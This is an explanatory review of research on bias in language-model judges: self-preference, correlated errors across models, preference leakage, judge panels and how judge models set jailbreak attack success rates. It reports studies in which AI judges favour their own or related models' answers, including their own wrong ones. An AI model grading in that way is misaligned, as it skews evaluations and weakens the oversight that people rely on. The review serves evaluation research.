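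The simplest measure of self-preference is how often a judge's own answers win, but a good model's answers should win often. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all the answers. Claude Opus 5 put its own answer above 99.4% of the other models' answers. The other judges also ranked Opus first overall, so this figure could partly reflect the quality of its answers. Researchers have to separate a judge's preference for its own answers from the quality of those answers, and each of the main studies since 2024 has tried to do this better than the last.

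### Recognition or familiarity?

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two explanations from 2024 for why models favour their own outputs. One comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, who found that models could recognise their own news summaries and tended to prefer them. Models that were better at recognising their own text preferred it more strongly, which suggested that recognition was part of the cause.

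Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed that judges prefer familiar text, whoever wrote it. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is $e^{-s}$, where $s$ is the text's average log-probability per word. The translation metric Prism-src uses $s$ as its score. If the model gives every word a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. More predictable text has lower perplexity, so a model's own text usually has low perplexity. Wataoka and colleagues found that judges rated low-perplexity answers more highly than people did, so a judge could favour its own answers without recognising them.

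Later evidence slightly favours recognition as the explanation. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, report that self-preference correlates more strongly with a judge's ability to recognise its own outputs, and with the length of those outputs, than with perplexity. But preference could also produce the apparent recognition, because a model that can't tell which of two answers it wrote may guess that it wrote the one it thinks is better.

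### Tasks with checkable answers

News summarisation has no objectively correct answer, so it is hard to tell whether a judge is wrong to prefer its own summary. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) avoided this difficulty by using mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions from MMLU and programming tasks. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents, and the analysis focused on pairs where exactly one answer was correct.

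Most of the strong models' self-preference was legitimate. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in one of these mathematics pairs, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the opponent's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time, and 73% of the time on MMLU. Stronger models tended to choose their own answers more often in such cases.

These results are compatible because strong models are seldom wrong. Suppose a judge's own answer is correct in 95 of 100 such pairs, and the judge chooses it in all 95 and in four of the other five. Then 95 of the 99 choices in its own favour (96%) are right, although it chooses its own answer in 80% of the pairs where that answer is wrong.

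Chen and colleagues found that judge models chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned step by step before giving a verdict. The reduction was largest for models trained to reason at length, and larger in mathematics and programming than on MMLU.

### Gold judgments for open-ended tasks

Most uses of judge models involve answers that nobody can check automatically. For these, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compare the judge with a "gold" judge that represents the true quality of the answers. Their measure, the DBG score, is

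$$\text{DBG} = w_{\text{judge}} - w_{\text{gold}},$$

where $w$ is the rate at which each judge prefers the first judge's own answers to another model's. If a judge prefers its own answers 70% of the time and the gold judge prefers them 60% of the time, the DBG score is 10 points.

The gold judgments were majority votes by GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, checked in a human study. If those three models overrate the same answers as the judge does, the score will understate the judge's bias.

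A judge that can't tell good answers from bad can also look biased on this measure. Suppose a weak model's answers should win 20% of the time, but it chooses at random when judging. It will pick its own answers half the time and get a DBG score of 30 points, although it has no preference for them. A strong model that chose at random would seem biased against its own answers.

### A control for hard questions

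The same problem affects the 86% figure from mathematics. If a model gets a problem wrong, it probably can't judge other answers to that problem well either. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a control. The researchers took questions where the judge's answer was worse than a reference model's, and replaced the judge's answer with a third model's answer that was also worse. If the judge favours its own work, it should choose its own answer over the reference model's more often than it chooses the third model's.

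They applied this control to four earlier studies, including those on checkable tasks, gold judgments and news summaries. The table averages the results over the judges tested on each task. The first column of figures gives the probability that a judge chose its own worse answer, and the second gives how much this exceeds the probability for another model's worse answer.

| Task | Chose own worse answer | Excess over control | Judges with a significant excess |
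|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 39% | 2 points | 2 of 11 |
| MMLU | 49% | 7 points | 7 of 11 |
| Programming | 33% | 4 points | 7 of 11 |
| General instructions | 38% | 7 points | 5 of 8 |
| Translation | 32% | 5 points | 3 of 3 |
| Truthfulness | 35% | 11 points | 3 of 3 |
| Reading comprehension | 33% | −3 points | 1 of 3 |
| News summaries | 48% | −21 points | 0 of 4 |

Only 51% of the earlier results remained statistically significant. On news summaries, the task that Panickssery and colleagues had studied, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the worse summary less often when it was their own than when another model had written it. This reversal depends on GPT-5's judgement of which summaries were worse.

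The paper's abstract and main text give incompatible accounts of how much self-preference remains after the control. The abstract links a figure of 89.6% to the results that stay significant, while the main text attributes 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty, which leaves 10.4% above the control. The individual results fit the main text much better. Across all 54 combinations of judge and task, judges chose their own worse answers about 40% of the time, only 3 percentage points more often than they chose other models' worse answers.

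The control also weakens the case for step-by-step reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues found that such reasoning reduced the excess in some cases but increased it in others, especially for Qwen models and on MMLU.

This is good evidence that authorship matters much less than the early figures suggested. But a judge can still give itself an unfair lead in a ranking even if authorship doesn't affect its verdicts. Suppose the judge and a rival each answer 80% of questions correctly and make independent mistakes. The judge accepts every correct answer. It also accepts half of the wrong answers to questions it gets wrong itself, and a tenth of those to other questions, no matter who wrote them.

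All the judge's own mistakes are on questions it can't answer, so it marks half of them correct and gives itself 90%. Only a fifth of the rival's mistakes are on those questions, so the rival gets 83.6%. The judge would pass Roytburg and colleagues' test and still score itself 6.4 points higher than the rival. This is the shared-error problem again, because the judge and the target are now the same model.

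*Verification Mirage* (2026) reports that models checking answers to questions about medical images accepted their own answers more readily than other models' answers. On average, this preference was stronger when the answers were wrong.

### Do checklists help?

A checklist might reduce self-preference because it replaces one broad judgement with many narrow ones. Pombal and colleagues tested this with 12 models on two benchmarks where a program can determine the correct verdict. One was IFEval, which has instructions such as "no commas", and the other was LiveCodeBench, where each criterion was a test that a computer program should pass. They measured how often a judge wrongly accepted a failed criterion, and calculated

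$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{wrong acceptances of its own outputs}}{\text{wrong acceptances of unrelated models' outputs}},$$

with each quantity expressed as a share of the failed criteria. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

On IFEval, the ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two judges had ratios significantly above 1. On LiveCodeBench, most judges had ratios significantly above 1, and GPT-5's was 20. A judge would get that ratio if, for example, it wrongly accepted 2% of other models' failed tests and 40% of its own. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge on this benchmark, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so high overall accuracy doesn't rule out a large self-preference.

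GPT-5's failures might be harder for any judge to spot. To check, the researchers grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges had graded them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in every group that contained any of its failures. The ratio for another OpenAI model, GPT-oss-120B, fell from 6 to between 1 and 2 in the two hardest groups, so difficulty may explain much of its apparent bias. This check doesn't rule out that GPT-5's programs contain the kinds of mistakes that GPT-5 misses. Roytburg and colleagues' control addresses that possibility more directly, but they didn't test GPT-5 as a judge.

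On IFEval, self-preference was much more severe when the judge chose between two answers than when it used a checklist. Checklists had no clear advantage over direct grading.

The researchers also tested judges on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with over 48,000 criteria written by people. Some of the criteria are subjective, such as whether a reply communicates well. No program can check these, so the researchers used a majority vote of five models as the reference. After a correction for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 overscored itself by 4.6 points out of 100, and the small model Gemma 3 4B overscored itself by 10.9. The two Llama judges showed no strong self-preference. Self-preference was greater on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy. It was also greater on criteria that describe a fault, where the judge has to decide whether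 to deduct points.

### The same answer before different judges

Another way to hold quality constant is to compare different judges' rankings of the same answer. Ansari and colleagues took each answer's average rank from the seven outside judges and subtracted the rank given by the judge that wrote it. The judges didn't know which model had written each answer. The answer's quality can't explain the difference, because it was the same for every judge.

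All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest difference, at 2.94 places. The reported results imply that it ranked its own answers between first and second on average, while the other judges ranked them between fourth and fifth.

This method also detects bias that win rates miss. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above only 19% of its rivals' answers, but still placed them 0.32 places higher than the other judges did. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answers 0.97 places higher than the other judges did, which was close to the maximum because those judges already ranked them about second.

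Numeric grades can suggest the opposite of rankings. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra graded its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. This can happen when a strict judge gives its own answers low grades and its rivals' answers even lower ones. Comparing grades between judges therefore requires correcting for each judge's strictness.

In a second experiment, the models played doctors in conversations with a simulated patient, and the preference was about half as large (0.53 to 0.62 places). Removing the grading criteria from the first experiment barely changed the preference, which was then 1.26 places.

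The outside judges are not a neutral standard, however. If GPT-5.6 Sol favours a type of answer that it also tends to write, its scores will differ from the other judges' even if its medical assessments are better. A physician review was incomplete when Ansari and colleagues published, so the results show that changing the judge changes the ranking, but not which judge is right.

### Telling the judge who wrote it

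Hiding the models' names may do little to reduce self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues revealed every model's name for 200 of the questions, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places, so most of the effect doesn't depend on names.

Chae and colleagues found a much clearer effect of labels by removing almost everything else that could affect the grades. They asked ten models to choose 20 story elements from the same list of 200, then had the models grade these selections from 1 to 7. The models didn't write stories, so none could benefit from its writing style. Each model still had recognisable tastes, and a simple classifier could identify which one had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

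Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average grades. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but almost every other judge also rated its selections highly. After correction for selection quality and judge strictness, the average self-preference among eight judges was 0.003 points. The other two judges hardly distinguished between selections, with at least 81% of their grades on two neighbouring values. Including them raised the estimate to 0.18 points, but that effect also disappeared when the analysis let self-preference vary between judges.

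The researchers then took selections that a judge had rated about equally and labelled each as the judge's own or another model's. Selections labelled as the judge's own got grades 0.43 points higher, whichever model had made them. Most judges raised the grades of selections labelled as their own and lowered the grades of the others. In a second test, on research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall grade by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the grade for feasibility.

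The type of label may explain why these results differ from Ansari and colleagues'. A model may not recognise "GPT-5.6 Sol" as its own name, but the label "your own selection" is unambiguous. Names can also carry a reputation. Chae and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Saraf and colleagues in which the label "Claude" raised scores from judge models from several companies. Evaluators should leave out both names and statements of ownership, but this won't make a judge neutral.

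### Disguising the author

If judges favour text they recognise as their own, changing the text might reduce the bias. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this with five judges on pairs of answers to reading-comprehension questions, one correct and one wrong. Judges were more likely to choose their own wrong answer when they recognised it as theirs, with a correlation of 0.63.

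Another model then replaced two words in each judge's answer with synonyms. The judges recognised their own answers less often and chose the correct answer more often. The edits don't seem to have worked by making the answers worse. People who compared 500 examples rated the two versions as equal in quality, and the edits had much less effect on judges that hadn't written the answer.

A more thorough disguise instead increased both recognition and self-preference. The researchers had the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. The judge could still distinguish the answers by the positions they took, and it chose the one that matched its own.

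To separate style from opinion, Mahbub and Feng paired each model's chosen option with the other model's explanation. The three stronger judges were more likely to choose their competitor's correct option when it came with an explanation they had written. The two weaker judges were more likely to stay with their original wrong option when it came with the competitor's explanation. Judges seem to be influenced both by an answer's style and by whether they agree with it. Disguising who wrote an answer can't remove the effect of agreement without changing what the answer claims.

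Two of the three judges that Roytburg and colleagues retested on this task showed no excess preference for their own answers. The third, Llama 4 Scout, showed an excess of 6.5 points. The disguise may therefore have partly changed something other than self-preference in the strict sense.

### Other remedies

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compares answers of equal quality and reports that asking the judge to grade several aspects separately reduces self-preference by 31.5% on average, which would leave more than two-thirds of the bias. In Ansari and colleagues' study, grading five separate criteria before ranking the answers barely changed the result.

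*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) is the broadest comparison of remedies for judge bias, covering nine strategies and five judges. The best strategy for several judges combined step-by-step reasoning, a list of criteria and a second run with the answers in reverse order. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't improve significantly. Agreement with people is a useful test of a judge, but it could rise without any change in how the judge treats its own answers.

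Soumik found that formatting had a larger effect than answer order. Four of the five judges chose text with headings and bullet points over plain text with the same content 73–97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators. A model that writes in this style and prefers it will appear to favour its own outputs. Evaluators can remove the advantage from formatting by giving all answers the same format before the judge sees them.

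They can also use several judges or exclude the judge's own model from the ranking, though a judge may still favour related models.

### Where the effect is small

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested whether models resist corrections to their own work. They collected drafts that broke a simple instruction, such as an instruction to write in capital letters, and found a small edit to fix each one. A program confirmed that each draft broke the instruction and that the edit fixed it. Either the model that wrote the draft or a model from another family then decided whether to accept the edit.

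Across 85 drafts and four mid-tier models, the models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of the good edits and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference was −5.1 points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7), so Guey and Bougault found no self-preference. They caution that the test could have missed effects smaller than about 13 points. The comparison models also differed greatly in strictness, rejecting between 9% and 44% of the edits, which makes the results for individual draft-writing models hard to interpret.

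Revision may be an easy case because the model can see the fault and doesn't have to choose between its own answer and another model's. The average preference is also small for mathematics, at about 2 points after controlling for question difficulty. It is larger for factual questions, translation and open-ended instructions, at roughly 5 to 11 points, but individual judges range from no preference to about 23 points. Results for programming are mixed, as one study found an average of 4 points and another found a far larger bias for GPT-5.

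Some judges also strongly favoured their own medical advice, by up to 11 points on a checklist and nearly three places in a ranking of eight. These estimates are uncertain because they compare a judge with other models rather than with doctors. Even so, a bias of 4 or 5 points can change the order of leading models, so a judge's ranking of its own answers is weak evidence when scores are close.

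## Is it enough to leave the judge's own model out of the ranking?

Leaving the judge out of the ranking is the simplest remedy for self-preference, but it isn't always enough. A judge that marks answers from its own knowledge will accept its own mistakes from any model that makes them, so the ranking is still distorted if some of the remaining models share more of those mistakes than others. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) notes that the makers of popular leaderboards such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard assume that excluding the judge is enough.

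### How alike are two models?

Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity because accurate models agree mostly by being right. Two models that each get 90% of questions right, with unrelated mistakes, are both right or both wrong on 82% of them. For two models that get half the questions right, the figure is 50%. Goel and colleagues therefore use a measure called CAPA. It has the same formula as Cohen's kappa, but the expected agreement comes from the models' accuracies. The observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over all questions. If the models' accuracies are $a_1$ and $a_2$ and every question has $n$ options, the agreement to expect from unrelated mistakes is

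$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{n-1}.$$

Two models that are each 70% accurate on ten-option questions should agree on 50% of them (0.49 + 0.09/9). If they actually agree on 70%, CAPA is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.4. A value of zero means the models agree no more often than their accuracies imply. An older measure, error consistency, treated any two wrong answers as agreement, whereas CAPA requires the same wrong answer. CAPA can also use the probabilities a model gives each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options don't count as disagreeing completely.

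### Similar models get higher scores

Goel and colleagues took 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, choosing ones that make sense without their answer options. Each of 39 models answered every question twice, once by choosing an option and once in its own words. The multiple-choice answers gave each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the answer key.

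Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B was right 51% of the time.

Across all the models, a judge's scores correlated with the models' similarity to that judge at 0.84 on average. Part of that correlation is not evidence of bias, because better models also tended to be more similar to the judges. With accuracy controlled for, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65 and statistically significant for all nine judges.

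The paper calls this affinity bias, after the tendency of recruiters to prefer candidates like themselves. A judge can show this bias without any such preference, because the errors it shares with a system can raise that system's score. The evidence is only correlational, and multiple-choice accuracy is an imperfect guide to the quality of free-text answers, so real differences in quality may explain some of the remaining link.

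The problem may get worse as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group from other developers. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups, even though it corrects for accuracy. Question difficulty didn't explain much of the trend.

### How often do models make the same mistake?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured the overlap directly in a larger survey of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% for random choices. The 60% and 42% figures are estimates of $m$ in the formula for questions with more than two answers.

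Models from the same company matched more often, by 2 points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models also matched more often, even if they came from different companies. The regression implies that two models one standard deviation above average in accuracy match about 13 points more often than two average models on the first leaderboard, and about 5 points more often on the second.

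Kim and colleagues also used some of the models as judges, with each judge's own answers as the key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

Random choice is a low baseline, since a tempting wrong option will attract many models, and people too. Models can also share a "wrong" answer because the question or its answer key is flawed. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same "wrong" answer. In six of them, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such questions were rare, so they can't explain most of the overlap between models.

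More recent models also share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better in 400 pairs with known labels. Each matched 91–93% of the labels, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. The study tested six leading models, including three versions of Gemini, and models from different companies shared errors about as much as the Gemini versions did with each other. The six models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models.

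Wrong labels could explain much of this pattern. Suppose several strong judges are each right 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, and 3% of the labels are wrong. The judges will usually all disagree with the wrong labels, so each will appear 92% accurate and their errors will appear to correlate at 0.33. Between a strong judge and a weak one that is right two-thirds of the time, the apparent correlation will be only 0.07. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors hardly changed their estimate, but they tested this on the weaker judges, whose real mistakes far outnumber the label errors.

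### Judges and their relatives

A judge and the models it ranks may be linked by more than shared knowledge. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges favour their own model family on open-ended questions, where style counts as well as correctness. Judges from four open-weight families compared answers from the same four families, and no judge scored its own output.

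Awuni and colleagues measured how much judges favour their own family by holding the candidate fixed and changing the judge. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of their comparisons when Qwen was the judge and 54.4% with the other judges, and Yi's won 49.7% when Yi was the judge and 42.1% with the others. The advantage was therefore 7.6 points for both, compared with 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama, and controlling for human verdicts on the same answers didn't reduce the effect. The more obvious method, comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, mixes this advantage with answer quality. Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's the worst, so by that measure Qwen favoured its family by 16 points and Yi didn't favour its own at all.

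Familiarity may be part of the reason. Judges assigned each word about twice the probability in answers from models in their own family as in other answers, and adding word probability to the regression reduced the family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference, because good answers may also be more predictable to a judge.

A related judge doesn't always change the ranking. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) tests AI agents on building financial models. Its judge, Claude Opus 4.8, came from the same company as the top two agents. When GPT-5.6 Sol regraded a sample of the work, it also put Claude Fable 5 first, ahead of the agent from its own company, and only the closely matched bottom three changed places. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, replaced its GPT-5.6 judge with Gemini 3.1 Pro and then with Claude Opus 5. Both new judges were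 more lenient, but their rankings correlated with the original at 0.92 and 0.94. These checks make a strong bias toward related models unlikely in those two benchmarks, but they can't detect a bias that all the judges share.

### Preference leakage

A model can also acquire a judge's preferences through its training data. Developers often train models on text written by a stronger model, and that stronger model or a relative may later be the judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, describe three ways in which the judge can be related to the model that wrote the training data:

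- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, by further training of the same model or by learning from its outputs.
- They belong to the same family.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained separate copies of a student model on each set of answers, then had the three teachers compare the students in pairs. The leakage score measures the percentage by which the win rate a judge gives its own student exceeds the average of the win rates the two teachers give that student. If GPT-4o prefers its student in 60% of comparisons and Gemini prefers the same student in 40%, the average is 50% and GPT-4o's rate is 20% above the average. The score averages this excess over both students.

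The table gives the scores for Mistral 7B students, with GPT and Gemini models as the teachers and judges.

| Judge's relation to the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had learned from the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Writer had learned from the judge, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 2.8% |

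The effect hardly weakened when the judge's preferences passed through an intermediate model. It was much smaller when a related model had written the data, as when GPT-4o was the writer and GPT-4 Turbo the judge. It didn't always appear even when the judge had written the data itself. Between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the score was −0.1% for the Mistral students and 1.7% for larger Qwen students.

The leakage score compares two judges with each other, so it can't show which of them is wrong. A separate test compared GPT-4's verdicts with human verdicts on pairs in which one answer came from a model related to GPT-4 through its training data, such as Vicuna. GPT-4 wrongly preferred the related model's answer 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly preferred the other answer. Paraphrasing the answers didn't help, but calibrating the judge on a separate set of labelled examples reduced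 the gap to 7.3 points.

An evaluator would often be unaware of the link, because developers seldom disclose their training data. The leakage score rose steadily with the share of data from the judge's model, with no safe threshold. The judges were no better than chance at recognising their students' answers, although 82% of the time a small classifier could tell which of the three teachers a student had learned from. Kim and colleagues report that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the companies have disclosed no direct relationship between the models.

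Using models from separate families doesn't rule out a common source either. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) describes a "leakage-free" design that keeps Yi and Llama models in separate roles, but acknowledges that both probably learned from the same web text.

### What a panel of judges can remove

Using several different judges might cancel out the bias of any one. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. They reported that a panel of smaller models from separate families outperformed a single large judge, was less biased towards its members' own model families, and cost less than a seventh as much.

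Suppose judge $j$ overrates system $i$ by $b_i + u_{ij}$, where $b_i$ is a bias that all the judges share and $u_{ij}$ is that judge's own. With $k$ judges, the average error is

$$b_i + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}u_{ij}.$$

If the individual biases are independent and average zero, their contribution shrinks as the panel grows. The shared bias stays the same however many judges take part. Averaging only partly removes family preference. If judges from three families each add 6 points to their relatives' scores, those relatives all gain 2 points in the panel's average, so the preference doesn't change how they rank against one another. A model with no relative on the panel is still at a 2-point disadvantage.

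Researchers often summarise the overlap between judges as a number of effective votes. If the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$, a panel of $k$ judges has

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

effective votes. This can't exceed $1/\rho$, even for a very large panel.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on three sets of language questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. On the main set, the correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On the other two sets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, though an evaluator would need labelled data to know which judge was best.

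Even when the panel was unanimous, its verdicts on the main set were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would almost never all be wrong together. Some of these errors may come from questions on which people disagree, but ambiguity isn't the main cause, because the panel had only 2.7 effective votes even on questions where at least 80% of people gave the same answer. Dawid and Skene's model, which gives more weight to judges that seem reliable, closed at most about a tenth of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

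The number of effective votes depends on what the panel is supposed to measure. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 judges had about two effective votes on whether an answer was right. The same panel estimated how human opinion was divided as accurately as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people.

Counting judges' votes as independent can also make a small difference between systems seem conclusive. When Hossain and colleagues treated every vote from ten judges as a separate observation, up to 28% of their comparisons appeared statistically significant but were no longer significant when each item was counted once.

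Panels work much better when wrong answers are unlikely to match. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were never unanimously wrong on 530 mathematics problems, but they were on 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions. In one case, all four gave a chemical energy in the usual unit when the question required a different one.

### Choosing more independent judges

Company names are a poor guide to whether judges make independent errors. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors all came from different companies. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that adding a checker from another family didn't reduce shared errors.

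Weaker judges can add independence, but they also add mistakes. On the 400 pairs that Hossain and colleagues tested, adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones raised the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and majority-vote accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% with only 1.4 effective votes. Li, Yu and Li had better results from replacing one or two strong but redundant judges in panels of five or seven. This raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and made the judges' errors more varied, but they needed labelled data to find the right replacements.

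*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) proposes a way to choose models without labels. The method compresses two models' answers to the same prompts, separately and together. If the joint file is much smaller than the combined size of the two separate files, the texts share a lot of structure. After corrections for length and character frequencies, models whose texts shared less structure were less likely to choose the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Groups of five models chosen this way gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than groups of similar ability. The relationship between individual pairs was modest (average correlation −0.22), and the models were answering questions, not judging.

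### Pulling judges towards a consensus

A panel's average can also serve as a target for correcting individual judges. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had ten models answer 500 prompts and judge one another's answers in pairs, producing an Elo rating for each model from each judge. It then trained a small neural network to adjust how much each verdict changes the ratings. The network's inputs include how closely each answer resembles the one the judge would give, and it is trained, without human labels, to bring every judge's ratings closer to the average of all ten.

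On 100 new prompts, the adjustment reduced the spread between judges by 63% and raised their average correlation with human ratings from 0.65 to 0.81. That is a large improvement for a typical judge, although each correlation covers only ten models. But the plain average of the ten judges' unadjusted ratings had a correlation of 0.89, so the network is useful mainly for correcting ratings when only one judge can be run.

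The method assumes that the judges' biases differ enough to cancel out. Zhang and colleagues prove in a simplified model that moving judges towards their average can't increase the total size of their biases. In that model, a judge's bias $\epsilon_k$ becomes

$$\alpha\epsilon_k + (1-\alpha)\bar{\epsilon},$$

where $\bar{\epsilon}$ is the average bias and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. The average of the new biases is still $\bar{\epsilon}$, so if most judges overrate long answers, the adjusted judges will too. A judge with less bias than the average can become worse, and the paper acknowledges that the best-calibrated judges may lose some accuracy.

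Another experiment removed the inputs that compare each answer with the judge's own. The judges then agreed with one another slightly more than under the full method, but their average correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51, lower than before any adjustment.

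## What can a safety score show when a model decides what counts as harmful?

Safety testers usually have no answer key. They try to get harmful output from a model, for example by disguising a request it would normally refuse (a jailbreak), and report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that worked. A judge model decides whether each reply is harmful, so the judge's verdict is the target.

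Developers use a judge model's verdicts to support three kinds of claim: a rate ("harmful in 2% of attempts"), a comparison ("safer than its predecessor") and an absence ("no harmful output found"). A rate is accurate only if the judge rarely misses harmful replies and rarely flags harmless ones. A comparison can be correct even with a poor judge if the judge's error rates are the same for both systems. An absence claim mainly requires a judge that misses very few harmful replies. False alarms matter less here because people can read the few flagged replies and dismiss the mistakes.

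### One set of replies, four attack success rates

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 replies. One judge was the HarmBench classifier, a model trained to recognise harmful replies. The other three were small general-purpose chat models given a short grading instruction. In the table, precision is again the share of a judge's flags that were right, and recall is the share of harmful replies it flagged.

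| Judge | Precision | Recall | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The last column follows from Gao's figures, which imply that people considered about 270 of the 596 replies (45%) harmful. Phi-3.5-mini caught 64.8% of those, or 175. Those 175 made up 81% of the replies it flagged, so it flagged 216, or 36% of the total. By the same calculation, a tester could report that 53% or 3% of the same replies were harmful, depending on the judge.

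Raw accuracy can make a judge look more reliable than it is. Qwen2.5-3B agreed with people on 57% of the replies, but a judge that called every reply harmless would have agreed on 55%.

The effect of these errors depends on how often the system really produces harm. If $\alpha$ is the true rate, $r$ the judge's recall and $f$ the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags, the expected score is

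$$\text{attack success rate} = r\alpha + f(1-\alpha).$$

When the true harm rate $\alpha$ is small, most replies are harmless, so the reported rate depends mostly on the judge's false-alarm rate $f$. The HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless replies. With the same error rates, it would report about 18% for a system whose true harm rate is 2%. Qwen2.5-7B as the judge would report about 1.3%, which is close to the true rate, but nearly three-quarters of its flags would be false alarms and it would miss most of the real harm. False alarms would probably be rarer if most of the replies were plain refusals. Even so, a reported rate of 2% means little unless the judge's false-alarm rate is well below 2%.

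Gao's results show how much judges can differ, but those results are a poor guide to how well the best current judges perform. The three chat models were small and old, and Gao didn't tune their instructions or test a leading commercial model. The classifier also had an advantage because its developers had built this dataset to validate it.

### No failures in a thousand attempts

Suppose a judge flags none of 1,000 replies. If it never misses anything, the usual 95% upper limit on the true rate of harm is 0.3%, because at that rate there would be only a 5% chance of 1,000 harmless replies in a row. If the judge catches only a share $r$ of harmful replies, flags appear at a rate of $r\alpha$ and the limit after $n$ attempts becomes approximately

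$$\alpha_{\max} = \frac{3}{r\,n}.$$

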